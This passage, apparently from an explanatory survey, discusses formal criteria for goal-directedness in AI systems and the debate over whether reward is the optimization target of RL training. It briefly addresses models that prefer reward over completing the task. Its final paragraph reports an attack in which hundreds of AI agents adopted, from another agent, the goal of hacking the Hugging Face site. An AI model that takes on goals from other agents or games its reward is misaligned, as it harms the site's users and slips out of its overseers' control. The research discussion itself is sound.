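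Of the people who proposed these criteria, only Kenton and colleagues discuss whether training could itself be an agent. They count the RL training process as one, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy. They generally don't count the learnt policy, because it is frozen and would not adapt. A developer could run a similar test on any training program. If the loss changes from (θ − 3)² to (θ − 5)², gradient descent goes to 5, while a rule that always moves by −0.2(θ − 3) still goes to 3. Temporal-difference learning would pass too, since its value estimates change with the reward even when its updates are not the gradient of any loss. However, the proof that the method finds the right agents assumes that they always choose optimally, and gradient descent may stop at a poor local minimum.

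The answer also depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues analyse an actor that follows a critic's advice. When the model includes all the parts, they find two agents, a critic whose objective is to predict the reward accurately and an actor whose objective is to get a high score from the critic. When it includes fewer variables, they find one agent that maximises reward. So the question of what a training run was optimising can have different correct answers for the whole system and for its parts.

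MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a goal predicts behaviour. They adapt a standard IRL method, maximum causal entropy. For each level of success at a given goal, they find the most random policy that achieves it. The score is the predictive accuracy of the best of these policies, minus the accuracy of guessing at random. A mouse that moves towards cheese on 80% of trials, with two directions to choose from, scores

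0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

One that always moves towards the cheese scores log 2, or 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

The realist and interpretive views give different answers in one of their experiments. They computed optimal policies for a windy grid world while widening the goal area from one square to four. The score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, but the best score they found for any function of the agent's position stayed above 32. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the reward it was optimal for. A realist would say the agent's objective was the wide goal, while an interpreter would say it was the narrow one. However, the experiment covered only finished policies, not the process that might have trained them.

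Each criterion leaves some of IRL's ambiguity in place:

| Criterion | What the observer needs | Rewards it can't separate | Where its inventors applied it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent or device | A trajectory, candidate goals and priors | Those with the same optimal actions | Paths in a grid world |
| Adapts to changed consequences | Experiments on the system | Those that make the same variables matter | Worked examples, including an actor and critic |
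| Predictive score | The ability to run other policies in the environment | Scaled, negated and shaped versions | Policies in a grid world |

All three approaches have difficulty distinguishing a reward from its negation. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a utility function and its negation score the same, and suggest a signed version of their measure that distinguishes them. Kenton and colleagues test whether a decision rule changes, and a system that minimised a variable would respond to changes in it just as a maximiser would. Orseau and colleagues average over every error rate from 0 to 1, so when there are only two actions, a system that always picks the worse action fits the goal exactly as well as one that always picks the better action. The problem is smaller in their grid world, which has four possible moves, because a wrong move can be wrong in several ways.

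Potential shaping cannot be detected from the predictive score if Φ is zero at the end, because the score uses undiscounted totals, in which the shaping terms cancel except for the starting value of Φ.

None of these papers tests its criterion on a record of parameter updates, and the predictive score would have to be applied carefully to one. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the utility functions are flexible enough. In a training run, each update fixes the next parameters exactly. Any deterministic update rule, even one that ignored its data, would therefore look perfectly goal-directed when measured against its own sequence of checkpoints. A coarser target, such as accuracy on a set of questions, would make the score informative.

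Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and a measure can compare only the goals that someone has specified. In their view, such a measure captures how well a modelling framework fits a system. They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the raw weights could not identify which task each network had learned.

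That experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem. Different weights can compute the same function, so running the networks on examples from both tasks would be an easier test than examining their raw weights. The point about unspecified goals is stronger and also applies to training. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still treats defining "goal" and "belief" precisely as an open problem for mathematicians.

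### Reward as the strength of an update

All these criteria treat a reward or utility as something a system tries to increase. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, disputed this for RL in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. As quoted in *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, he argued that deep RL agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake, and that reward doesn't express how good an outcome is, because its actual effect is to shape the network. De Font Reaulx describes a similar tension in theories of natural agents, where reward has to supply signals for learning and also be what the agent tries to achieve.

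The claim about what reward does concerns the training process, and REINFORCE shows why it is appealing. The vectors ∇log π(a_t | s_t) in each update come from what the model did, and the returns set only the size and sign of the step along each one. An action that the model never tries contributes nothing to the update, however high its return would have been. The reward also doesn't reliably show whether a single action was good, since under a shaped reward, trying the better action can make it less likely.

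The reply is that training still selects policies for reward. The average REINFORCE update is the gradient of expected return, so small steps raise the return on average. Developers strengthen this selection when they keep only the runs that score well. *When is reward ever the optimization target* attributes to the writer Gwern the view that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms.

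For REINFORCE, both descriptions are true, because multiplying updates by returns is how the method increases the expected return. In other algorithms, one description can be true without the other. In Nota and Thomas's example without the outer discount, the reward still sets the strength of every update, but the updates on average drive the return as low as possible. Conversely, a program that searches through plans and picks the one with the highest predicted reward uses reward as a target even if it never updates a parameter. A note added to Turner's essay in 2023 limits its scope to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE and PPO.

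Turner's claim about what agents value concerns the trained model. The essay calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Suppose one model cares about the task and another about the reward, and both behave identically throughout training. They earn the same returns, so the reward does not favour either. To tell them apart, someone has to create a situation in which the task and the reward conflict.

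A model's goals can also come from sources other than its reward. *Math for AI safety* cites the July 2026 attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted from another AI agent the goal of hacking the site. They did so while running, so a record of their training updates would not have contained that goal.
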